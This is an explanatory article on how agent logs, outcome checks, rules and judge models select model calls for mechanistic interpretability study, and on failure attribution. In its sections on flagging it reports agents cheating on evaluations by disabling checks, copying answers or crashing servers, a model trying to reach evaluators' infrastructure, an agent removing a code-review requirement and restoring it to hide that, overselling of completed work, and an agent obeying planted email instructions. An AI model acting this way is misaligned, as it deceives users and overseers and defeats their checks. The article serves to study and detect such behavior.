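# What is missed when agent logs decide which model calls get a mechanistic study

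## How agent logs are narrowed down to a few model calls

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as booking a trip, fixing a software bug or answering a customer. The model only turns text into more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the code around the model the harness. The harness writes the prompt, sends it to the model, runs any tool the answer names (such as a web search or a database query), adds the result to the next prompt and repeats this until the task ends.

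When an agent fails, investigators can look for the cause in the log of what happened or in the computations inside the model. The log is easy to search and the computations are hard to study, so investigators often use the log to choose which model calls to study. They flag suspicious episodes, pick the call in each that seems responsible, and analyze the model's computations only for those calls. This coarse-to-fine procedure, which can be called triage, saves a lot of work, but if the early steps miss a cause, the later ones never examine it.

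### Episodes, calls and logs

An episode is one complete run of an agent, or of several agents working together, on a task, from the instruction to the final result. A call is one request to a language model within an episode, with its input and output. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend the relevant history each time. The input to the thirtieth call may contain most of the output of the first twenty-nine, so an early mistake can appear in the input of every later call.

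The log is the saved record of an agent's run. At best it holds the exact input and output of every model call and the result of every tool call. Many logs hold less. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists among the main risks of these systems that few deployed ones keep detailed records of reasoning paths, intermediate states or messages between agents. To study a call from the inside, an investigator needs its exact input, so as to run it again, and access to the model's internal numbers.

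Much of the readable text in a log is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. This reasoning is itself model output and may omit the actual cause of the model's choice, even when a line such as "the customer is upset, so a refund would settle this" looks like an explanation of what follows.

A flag marks an episode or a call for closer study. It can come from an outcome check (such as whether the software passed its tests), a fixed rule, or a second language model acting as judge. An episode is failing if its result or process is bad by the study's own definition, even if no one noticed.

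### Looking inside a call

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the model has a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer reads from that list, computes a result and adds it back. Within the layers, attention heads move information from one position to another, and feed-forward blocks process the information already at a position. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs by what these components do, and four of their tools are relevant here.

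In circuit analysis, researchers look for the small network of model components that produces a given output, then test the result by intervening on that network. In the standard example, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers traced this to 26 attention heads with distinct roles, including heads that detect the repeated name and heads that copy the other name to the output. A newer variant, circuit tracing, produces a separate graph for each prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes such a graph as a set of weighted arrows that run from the words of the prompt, through internal features, to candidate next words.

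Activation patching is the usual intervention. The researcher runs the model on an input that produces the behavior being studied ("The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris") and on an altered input that does not (the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower). The researcher then repeats the altered run with one component's activations copied from the first run. If "Paris" had a probability of 0.9 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, and copying the activations raises it to 0.7, the component has restored 0.6 of the lost 0.8, or 75%. This is evidence that the component helps cause the behavior, since the researcher changed nothing else in the altered run.

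A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the activations. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict, before a web agent had written anything, whether it would try to use a page element that does not exist. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but researchers need an intervention to determine whether the model uses it.

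A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder translates the activations into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at any time, and it is trained to rebuild the original activations from those few. The entries, called features, tend to match recognizable concepts better than neurons do and often serve as the building blocks of a circuit.

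### Why only a few calls get this treatment

A full sweep of activation patching takes one pass through the model for every component, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, and testing combinations of components takes more. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of each patch, is much faster, but researchers then confirm the promising candidates with activation patching.

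*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports run times for a method that retrains a model so that a behavior depends on a smaller circuit. The median run took 2.95 hours on one A100, a data-center GPU. Runs ranged from about 20 minutes on GPT-2 to 17.5 hours on a model with four billion parameters, which is still small compared with the models behind most current agents. Testing all pairs of connections in the unmodified circuit would finish within a day in only 15 of 32 cases. The run times include the retraining, so they are only a rough guide to how long it would take to study a single call.

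Circuit tracing also takes human time, because a researcher has to sort a graph's many individual features into meaningful groups by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do this sorting. On a task about capitals that requires one intermediate step, the model's groups included one for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. They then annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and used a judge model to flag the ones worth a person's attention. Mechanistic studies are therefore becoming less demanding, but so far researchers still have to select what to examine, at a later stage than before.

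Selection also happens within a call. This kind of graph explains one next word, but a call in an agent may produce hundreds, so the method in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* traces only selected words of the reasoning.

### A published method, from history to sentence

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, do part of the narrowing by calculation. In their opening example, a customer asks a customer-service agent about a delayed shipment, and the agent issues a refund. Nothing crashes and the customer may well be pleased, so a search for errors would miss the refund. The method starts from the refund and calculates which part of the history made it likely.

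It first cuts the episode into components $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ in order of time. Each is either one observation (a user message, a tool result, a retrieved memory) or one action of the agent (a thought, a tool call), and the last is the action to explain, $a_T$. The investigator then reveals the history to the model one component at a time. After each addition the investigator computes the log-probability that the model assigns to the action it in fact took, and the change since the step before:

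$$\psi_i = \log p(a_T \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}$$

The components with the highest gain $g_i$ go on to the next stage.

Suppose that in the refund case $\psi$ is −9.2 after the customer's message, −8.9 after the tool result that confirms the delay, −2.3 after a retrieved memory of earlier refunds that earned high ratings, and −0.7 after the agent's own thought. The gains are then 0.3 for the tool result, 6.6 for the memory and 1.6 for the thought. The memory has the largest gain, raising the probability of a refund from about 1 in 7,300 to 1 in 10.

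Under this formula, the gains add up to the total rise in $\psi$ from the first component to the last, so the method divides a fixed sum among the components. The division depends on their order. If two memories carry the same lesson, the one that comes first is assigned most of the gain. Qian and colleagues count the ordering as a strength because, they argue, tool results and memory updates arrive in sequence and an explanation should reflect that.

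The second stage goes through the selected component sentence by sentence. Write $C_{\le i}$ for the history up to and including that component. Each sentence $s$ gets two scores:

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid C_{\le i}) - \log p(a_T \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid C_{\le i})$$

Drop is large if removing the sentence makes the action much less likely, which suggests that the sentence was necessary. Hold is high if the sentence alone supports the action nearly as well as the full history does, or better. The final score is the sum of the two. The term for the full history cancels, so the score compares the sentence alone with the history without that sentence.

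This takes little compute compared with what the previous section describes. If observations and actions alternate, an episode of 40 calls has 80 components, and the first stage takes 79 scoring passes. The second stage adds about two passes per sentence.

The evidence behind the method is limited. Qian and colleagues tested it on eight trajectories (their word for the recorded course of an episode), all from one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which also did the scoring. They designed seven of the trajectories and took one from a public benchmark. Half show normal behavior and half show a hidden fault, such as an agent obeying instructions planted in an email. Five annotators marked the sentences they thought had driven the final action, and only sentences marked by all five counted as correct. The method's top-ranked sentence was correct in 94% of cases. This result applies only to the sentence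 stage, which searched components the first stage had already chosen, and the episodes were built around a particular memory or tool result. The first stage did much worse on a larger and more varied set. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of gain ranked the annotated main cause first in 36.9% of 1,349 trajectories.

Both stages examine text. They identify a sentence but don't explain how the model got from that sentence to a refund. Qian and colleagues mention that scores based on gradients or attention could replace the deletions in the second stage. Those scores would draw on the model's internals, but they would still only rank sentences.

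Circuit analysis would be a further step, but it needs a model call to study, and the method supplies a piece of history instead. If the model wrote that piece, as with an early thought, the obvious candidate is the call that wrote it. If the piece is a tool result or a memory, the candidate is the call that turned it into an action. Sometimes several calls drew on the same memory, so the investigator has to choose among them.

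### Surface-level and trajectory-level failures

How much that further step can explain depends on what went wrong. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues divide agent failures into two levels in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a position paper that was an earlier version of the web-agent study.

In a surface-level failure, the model generates something incorrect at the point of output, such as a malformed tool argument, an incorrectly recalled fact or a command with a syntax error. In one example, an agent looking for attractions in Hong Kong picks the right link but leaves off a closing parenthesis. The error is visible in the text of a single call, and researchers have already isolated the mechanism behind many failures like this.

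In a trajectory-level failure, the error is in what the agent set out to do, and the output can still be well formed. For example, an agent asked to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com instead runs a Google search and clicks through to Wikipedia. Such a failure can come from one wrong decision that later steps carry out correctly. It can also build up, as when an agent drifts from its goal over a long episode or persists with an approach despite contrary evidence.

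Triage has to account for the fact that a trajectory-level failure may appear at a later step than the one where it began. Any number of steps can execute properly between a wrong decision and the bad result. Zhu and colleagues sketch a case in which an agent misperceives something at one step. The mistake constrains its reasoning two steps later and its choice of tool two steps after that, but the failure becomes visible only seven steps after the original error. An investigator who opened the call where the failure appeared would be studying a sound computation on a bad input.

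Aghzal and colleagues expect some cases to fall between the two levels. The division also doesn't depend on how many causes a failure has. The unrequested refund is a trajectory-level failure because the refund command itself was in order, yet a single memory may have caused it. The division marks where the localized methods have a record of success, mostly at the surface level, and where they have little. The later paper omits the taxonomy but keeps the view that explaining agents requires both behavioral and mechanistic analysis. Triage is one way to combine them.

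### A running example

Suppose a company has logs of 10,000 episodes of 40 calls each, or 400,000 calls in all, and 1,000 of the episodes fail. Of these, 300 fail from a conspicuous cause, which tends to end in an error message or an obviously broken result, and the flags catch 90% of them. The other 700 fail from an inconspicuous cause, which lets the episode run smoothly to a plausible but bad result, and the flags catch 10% of them. The flags also pick out 90 episodes that didn't fail.

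| Episodes | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing, conspicuous cause | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Failing, inconspicuous cause | 700 | 70 | 630 |
| Sound | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |
| All | 10,000 | 430 | 9,570 |

The investigators see only the 430 flagged episodes, and from those they pick 20 calls for circuit analysis, or one in every 20,000 calls in the logs. Analyzing all 400,000 calls at three hours each would take one processor about 137 years, so it is reasonable to study only a selection.

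Close reading shows that 340 of the 430 flagged episodes, or 79%, are real failures, so the flags look good to anyone who sees only those episodes. Those episodes alone don't reveal recall, the share of all real failures that are flagged, which is 340 out of 1,000, or 34%. If the 20 calls come from 20 flagged episodes drawn at random, about 13 will involve the conspicuous cause, three will involve the inconspicuous one, and four will come from episodes in which nothing went wrong. Statistical corrections can repair part of this imbalance, provided someone also examines unflagged episodes.

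### What triage takes for granted

The investigators would like to say something about all 1,000 failures on the strength of those 20 calls. For that they need four assumptions.

- The cause sits in few calls. Ideally each failing episode has a decisive call, one whose correction alone would have turned the episode into a sound one. If 40 calls each push the outcome slightly in the same direction, a total gain of 6 in log-probability comes to 0.15 per call, and no call stands out.
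- The cause shows within one episode. A purchasing agent that prefers one supplier in 55% of evenly matched choices has a real bias, but any single purchase will look reasonable.
- The cause leaves a trace in the text. Judge models read the log, and the method of Qian and colleagues adds and removes parts of it. If the chain of thought gives a respectable reason and the actual one exists only in the activations, nothing in the log directs an investigator to that call.
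- The flagged cases fairly represent the rest. In the example they do not. The conspicuous cause accounts for 30% of all failures and for 79% of the flagged ones, so investigators who generalized from their flagged failures would spend most of their effort on the smaller problem.

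## Flagging episodes: what outcome checks and judge models pass over

Triage begins by flagging episodes. The flag can come from an outcome check, a rule or a judge model that reads the transcript (the part of the log that shows what the agent wrote, did and received). Each method misses different failures, so the choice of method limits what the later steps can find.

### Outcome checks

An outcome check is easy to run and applies the same test to every episode, but it records a success even when the agent reached a good result by a bad process.

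The unrequested refund that Qian and colleagues describe is an example of this. The agent's memory of highly rated refunds led to it, and the customer may well rate this one highly too. If the harness stores that rating, another unrequested refund becomes more likely, while the company's satisfaction figures improve.

The refund is only an illustration, but one of the eight analyzed episodes resembles it. A family finance assistant had instructions to favor extreme frugality. The user ignored its advice, bought an expensive gaming laptop and later reported that the laptop had helped earn $800. When the user asked about a $1,000 chair, the assistant recommended buying it. The user's report about the laptop received the highest score of any component in the history. A check on whether the user got a clear answer would have passed this episode.

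Agents also cheat on tests, and some of that cheating earns a pass. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. CAISI went back through its old evaluation logs and found several kinds:

- On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 searched the web for a published walkthrough and copied the answer from it.
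- On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, o4-mini had to repair code in which an internal check was failing. It disabled the check.
- On CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a specific known vulnerability. GPT-4o instead sent the server an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding, which the grader accepted as proof of success.

Successes of this kind made up 0.3% of the logs on Cybench and 4.8% on CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% of logs contained a success achieved by looking up newer code, and 0.2% contained one achieved by disabling checks. Hamin and Edelman present all these figures as lower bounds. An investigator who opened only failed episodes would have missed all of these cases.

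Successful episodes often contain smaller faults. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), human experts labelled every step of 1,000 episodes from four existing benchmarks as correct, neutral or incorrect. Depending on the benchmark, 3.8% to 14.0% of steps were incorrect in successful episodes, compared with 31.9% to 64.6% in unsuccessful ones. Flagging only failed episodes therefore selects those with a higher share of wrong steps, but it misses many wrong steps that did no visible harm that time.

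Outcome checks also err in the other direction. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reviewed τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers. They first wrote a rubric based on tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often. Two judge models then received each transcript with the reference answer but without the grade, and judged whether the agent should have passed. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. Nine had reference answers inconsistent with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

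With the faulty tasks removed, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that agents solved about 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts. An investigator who attributed the failures on those tasks to the model would have searched its internals for a problem that was in the benchmark.

### Rules

A rule flags a fixed symptom, such as a tool error or an unusual length. Rules take little enough compute to run on every transcript, and anyone can see why a rule fired. They can also catch conduct that the outcome does not reflect. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports such a case. AISI had misconfigured a hacking task, so it had no solution and every attempt would have counted as an ordinary failure. A security alert revealed that one model had tried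 so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

Simple counts can also separate failures that a pass rate lumps together. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers all 6,390 transcripts from the institute's tests of agents built on nine models, which attempted 71 hacking exercises, so no flag narrowed the selection. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, with about 30% of their messages declaring the task unsolvable. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call every turn. Someone looking for the mechanism behind a failure needs to know which of these happened, because a refusal and a lack of skill probably have different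 causes inside the model.

AISI's summary gives no error rate for its sorting of messages. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* includes a separate validation step, in which investigators compare a subset of the results with a ground truth and use several human annotators when labels require judgment.

How well an episode's length works as a sign of failure depends on the benchmark. In three of the four benchmarks that Fan and colleagues used, unsuccessful episodes were longer on average than successful ones. On GAIA, a set of research questions, they averaged 7.8 steps against 4.0. On BFCL, a test of tool use, unsuccessful episodes were shorter, at 9.6 steps against 11.5, because the benchmark ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool. A rule that flags long episodes would therefore work on GAIA but mislead on BFCL. The smallest of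 the five models they sampled also tended to stop early on hard tasks, which left it less time to accumulate wrong steps.

The main weakness of rules is that someone has to anticipate the symptom. A rule that flags every refund no customer requested would catch the refund case, but a company would probably write that rule only after noticing the problem.

### Judge models

A judge model can look for behavior whose wording and steps vary between episodes. It needs a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether the behavior is present, and someone has to check its verdicts.

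CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the system behind the cheating cases. Three reviewer models each received the transcript, the original grade, the intended solution and a rubric for that benchmark. The rubric listed known ways to cheat, with examples of what to include and exclude, and had an "other" category. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5. Staff then checked every reported case of successful cheating by hand. This manual check removes false alarms, but it can't show how many cases the reviewers missed, and CAISI acknowledges that there may be some.

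Reviewers became much more reliable once they knew the intended solution. A judge model would probably also assess the refund more reliably if its prompt included the company's refund policy. Without the policy, it could mistake the episode for good customer service, especially if the agent's chain of thought contains a respectable reason.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers about 8,600 sessions of ordinary agent use, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from the research organization's own work. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, checked the sessions for overselling, which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a check or a review without the user's permission. In one example, a code change needed another person's approval before it could go live. The agent told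 the user that it was merging the change, removed the approval requirement, merged, and then restored the requirement. The change went live, and the settings looked as they had before.

| Behavior and source | Sessions | Present | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, public sessions | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Monitor evasion, Transluce's own | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, public sessions | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
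| Overselling, Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. To refine the rubrics, Transluce ran them on 100 randomly drawn sessions, read cases that the judge had called severe, and compared the verdicts with a small set of hand-labeled transcripts. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the strongest argument against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it, and staff reviewed the disagreements. The rubrics also require the judge to resolve doubt about severity in the agent's favor. These steps make the severe cases believable, as intended, but give much less assurance about the sessions that the judge cleared.

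The severe cases, about one in eight of the public sessions in which the judge found monitor evasion, would make a poor sample for triage because almost half came from one user. Investigators who took 20 of them for circuit analysis would largely be studying that person's way of working. The user may have had so many severe cases because their projects had explicit review rules for the agent to break. A session with no review requirement can't contain monitor evasion.

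Transluce also found omissions harder to catch than active misconduct. A disabled test appears at one identifiable place in the transcript. But if an agent calls its work ready to merge without starting the required review, the judge has to read the whole transcript to confirm that the review is missing. Transluce left laziness out of the study for similar reasons.

How strict a judge should be depends on what its verdicts are for. Kirgis and colleagues argue that investigators looking for rare and dangerous acts, such as an agent deleting a database, should design the search to avoid missing cases, because a person can quickly dismiss false alarms. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers for the same reason. Transluce wanted a credible rate of severe cases, so it took more care to limit false alarms. A judge tuned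 for that purpose may be too strict for choosing which episodes to study.

### How well judges grade single steps

After judging a whole episode, triage still has to find the call where things went wrong. *AgentProcessBench* tests this with 8,509 labeled steps from five models working on 200 tasks. Two experts labeled each episode independently, agreed on 89.1% of steps, and settled the rest by discussion. Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also counts as incorrect until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

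Fan and colleagues had 20 language models judge these episodes. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning switched on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. A judge that marked every step correct would score a little over 60%, going by the published shares of correct steps. In 65.8% of episodes, Gemini correctly identified the first error or correctly found no error. All 20 judges are older than Opus 5, which Transluce used, so current models may do better.

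Fan and colleagues examined the best judge and the best openly available one in detail, and found that both marked too many steps as correct, often including neutral ones. When researchers use judges to flag failures, this bias produces more missed failures than false alarms, and missed failures are harder to notice because nobody reads the unflagged episodes.

Judges do worse on long episodes. On the longest quarter of episodes in each benchmark, agreement on steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the judge, and accuracy on the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Fan and colleagues read through the judges' mistakes and found that judges overlooked factual errors and policy violations, especially when these were small or buried in long texts. They don't report how often this happened. It still matters for triage, because investigators hope the judge will find small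 early errors in long episodes.

### Why flags are still worth using

Reading transcripts at random is a slow way to find rare behavior. At the rate Transluce found for severe monitor evasion, a reader would go through about 53 public sessions for each case. At 0.1%, the lowest rate in CAISI's results, each case would take about 1,000 transcripts. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss behavior this rare, and it could not feasibly read every transcript by hand.

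In the running example, flags help much more in finding failures with a conspicuous cause than those with an inconspicuous one. Someone reading the company's 10,000 episodes at random finds one failure with a conspicuous cause in every 33 episodes. Among the 430 flagged episodes, the rate is one in every 1.6, so flags make the search about 21 times as efficient. For failures with an inconspicuous cause, the rate rises from one in 14 at random to one in 6 among the flagged, which is only 2.3 times as high. These figures count only human reading, not running a judge on all 10,000 transcripts.

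So an investigator who wants examples of a rare and conspicuous failure should use flags, though not to judge how common each cause is.

### A check to run before trusting a flag

Investigators can measure recall directly if they have a set of known failed episodes. They mix these with ordinary episodes, run the flags as usual and count how many of the known failures are flagged. They have to count each kind of failure separately, because the same flags may catch nearly all of one kind and almost none of another.

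AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that staff had found by hand, to estimate how often the monitor misses a case. AISI published no figure for that rate and treats its results as lower bounds. Cases that people have noticed are probably easier to detect than average, so recall on them is likely to overstate recall on all cases.

Tasks with no honest solution avoid some of this problem, because any pass must come from cheating and nobody needs to spot the cheating first. According to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated on a majority of them.

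Investigators can also cause a failure on purpose. To produce the refund case, they would add memories of highly rated refunds to the agent's memory store, run the agent on real questions about late deliveries, and keep the episodes in which it refunds a customer who never asked for a refund. A live run is better than editing an old log because an edited step would be inconsistent with the steps after it.

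Suppose the company in the running example plants 50 failures of each of four kinds. All the numbers here are invented. The last column shows how many failures at least one flag caught, with a 95% confidence interval for recall.

| Planted failure | Outcome check | Rules | Judge | Any flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool fails, agent reports success | 41 | 46 | 38 | 47 (84–98%) |
| Agent alters a record to pass a closing check | 0 | 9 | 29 | 31 (48–74%) |
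| Agent skips the required identity check | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 (14–37%) |
| Agent issues an unrequested refund | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 (3–19%) |

The flags caught 94 of the 200 planted failures, or 47%, but that rate depends on how many of each kind the company planted. If unrequested refunds made up 70% of its real failures and the other kinds 10% each, the same flags would catch about 24%.

The separate rows also show what to fix. A rule that looks for a missing call to the identity-check tool would catch all 50 cases in the third row and take almost no compute. For the refunds, the company could give the judge its refund policy, much as CAISI gave its reviewers the intended solutions. It would then have to plant new failures and measure again, because a rubric's score on the failures used to tune it will overstate its accuracy. Kirgis and colleagues likewise say that human labels should come from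 transcripts not used to refine the rubric.

Planted failures cover only the kinds someone has thought of. A company that had never considered unrequested refunds would have left out the last row and reported a recall of 60%. To find kinds missing from its list, it would also have to read a random sample of unflagged episodes.

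## Picking the call when several calls share the cause

After a flag selects an episode, investigators have to decide which of its calls to study. Researchers call this task failure attribution. They give a person or a judge model the log of a failed episode and ask which agent caused the failure and at which step. A step is one agent's turn, usually one model call. In most benchmarks, the correct answer is a single step, but in many episodes more than one call contributed to the failure.

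### What counts as the decisive call

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a definition that much later work has adopted. Write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if an episode $\tau$ fails and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it succeeds. Now replace the action at step $t$ with a correct one, keep everything before it, and call the resulting episode $\tau^{(t)}$. The error at step $t$ is decisive if

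$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0$$

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause.

The definition is less clear about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". This could mean only that the agents respond to the corrected step, so a later mistake may still ruin the result. It could also mean that later mistakes are corrected too, in which case correcting the first serious mistake would nearly always make the episode succeed, even if that correction alone would not. Triage needs the first reading, because correcting a decisive call has to be enough by itself.

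### How often judges find the step

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for the task, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, labeling the responsible agent and step. An algorithm generated most of the systems, and their episodes have at most 10 steps. The longer episodes, of up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system.

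The researchers tried three ways of using GPT-4o as a judge: having it read the whole log at once, go through the log step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best at identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and going step by step was best at identifying the step, with 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the step in 11.6% of cases on the same average.

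Current models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra found the labeled step in 52.4% of the short episodes. Opus 4.8 did best on the long ones, which average 29 steps, finding it in 39.3%.

These are small tests. Zheng and colleagues don't state how many episodes they used, but all their percentages fit 63 short episodes and 28 long ones. The best scores would then be 33 out of 63 and 11 out of 28, with 95% confidence intervals of about 40–64% and 24–58%. On the long episodes, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each found one fewer step than Opus 4.8, so the ranking of the top models means little.

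The same model can also score higher with a better prompt. In *DoVer* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and reminded the judge of the annotators' guidelines. These changes raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24% on the long episodes, with the correct answer to the task supplied.

More complete logs help too. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the input it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that at least 21% of Who&When's failures could not be reliably attributed from such logs. The paper added 220 new failures with full inputs, tool results and system descriptions. A judge that could search these logs found the step responsible in 30% of cases, but in only 17% without the inputs and descriptions. A company that saves only its agents' outputs would therefore be much less able to choose the right call.

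### Probes that find more than the judge's answer

Zheng and colleagues also recorded activations inside seven small judge models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) at the end of each step in a transcript. They used labeled episodes to train a probe to distinguish the failing step from the others. On a new episode, the probe scored every step, and they took the highest-scoring one as the predicted failure.

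The probes were right about the step more often than the judges' written answers were. With Qwen 7B on short episodes, the probe was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting methods. Across the seven models, the probes scored 37–48% on short episodes and 18–29% on long ones.

This comparison favors the probes somewhat, because they learned from labeled failures and the prompted judges did not. A probe might also partly learn where in an episode annotators tend to place the error. The researchers don't report a comparison with a predictor that uses only the step's position, which they would need to rule this out. They trained a probe at each of two points in every layer but don't explain how they chose which one to report. If they picked it by its test score, the reported result is too high.

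A second experiment provides better evidence that the judges can use this information. The researchers found attention heads that tended to focus on the failing step, and other heads that strongly influenced the answer. They took a vote among the first group and added a signal for the step with the most votes to the second group. This raised Qwen 7B's score on short episodes from 14.3% to 30.2% without using the correct label for the episode being judged.

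For triage, a probe on a small open model could add candidates to those a larger judge proposes. But the probe examines the small model's internals as that model reads the log, so it reveals nothing about the internals of the agent that failed. The best prompted model also outscored every probe.

### Why experts pick different steps

All these scores assume that the label is right. The annotators of Who&When were themselves unsure about 15–30% of their first-round labels and settled those cases by discussion. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the long episodes, they considered the label uncertain in 14. Some cases had more than one problem:

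- In nine, the system had made several attempts within one session, each with its own plan and its own mistake.
- In five, the fault lay between two agents. In one example, the coordinating agent told the web agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
- In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step.

GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. GPT-4o matched it in 44% and 24%, respectively. Ma and colleagues first compared the judges' answers with the labels, so they may have looked harder for problems where the two differed. That would exaggerate the gap, but it doesn't account for the episodes with several separate attempts.

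In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption of a single correct answer. Three experts independently read 289 failed episodes and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. An expert who expects a web search first will object when the agent starts by writing code, while another expert will accept it. Some may come from oversight or from different thresholds for marking a step, because the experts didn't discuss their labels. In and colleagues attribute the low scores of earlier judges to benchmarks that accept only one answer. Their own judges ranked the marked steps far better than chance. But agreeing with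 experts on a ranking is easier than naming one exact step, so the result doesn't show that judges could reliably choose a call for circuit analysis.

Benchmarks also differ in which step they count as the failure when one agent makes an error and another doesn't catch it. Suppose an agent invents a fact and a checking agent approves it two steps later. Under the rule in Who&When, the invented fact is the decisive error, because it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the episode succeed. Chen, Wang and colleagues assign the failure to the checking step, because the system could still have recovered until then. The choice determines whether a mechanistic study examines why a model invented the fact or why a model failed to catch the invention.

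### Joint causes and the duty to check

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, blame both calls in a case like this. They ran a system in which a planner divided up grade-school math problems, three solvers worked in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. They introduced faults on purpose and reran the episodes to find which faults had mattered.

The paper's main text reports that a solver and the aggregator were joint causes in 95–98% of the incidents that ended badly. However, the counts for its three separately generated sets of problems are 56 of 57 (98.2%), 43 of 47 (91.5%) and 39 of 41 (95.1%), so the range should start at 91%. Across all three sets, 138 of 145 incidents (95.2%) had joint causes.

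The system's design helps explain the high rate. Du and Chen gave the aggregator an explicit duty to combine the solvers' answers by a declared rule, and they count a breach of duty as a cause if fulfilling the duty would have prevented the failure. Suppose the rule is a majority vote. If one solver is wrong and the other two are right, the final answer can be wrong only if the aggregator breaks the rule. Most episodes with a single faulty solver would then end with a correct answer and not be counted, and nearly all the rest would have two causes.

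The verdicts also depend on which duties the investigators assign. When Du and Chen kept the facts of each incident fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. The 95% therefore applies to systems with a designated safeguard, judged by one particular standard, and does not estimate how often ordinary agent failures have joint causes.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in Who&When. In 58.7% of its episodes, an agent whose role included checking or coordination stayed silent through the labeled error and was not blamed. Nobody can rerun those logs to test whether an objection would have helped, so the figure only shows that many failures had a second call worth considering.

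### Two faulty calls, worked through

Two calls can share a cause in different ways. In both invented versions of the refund case below, calls 8 and 15 are at fault.

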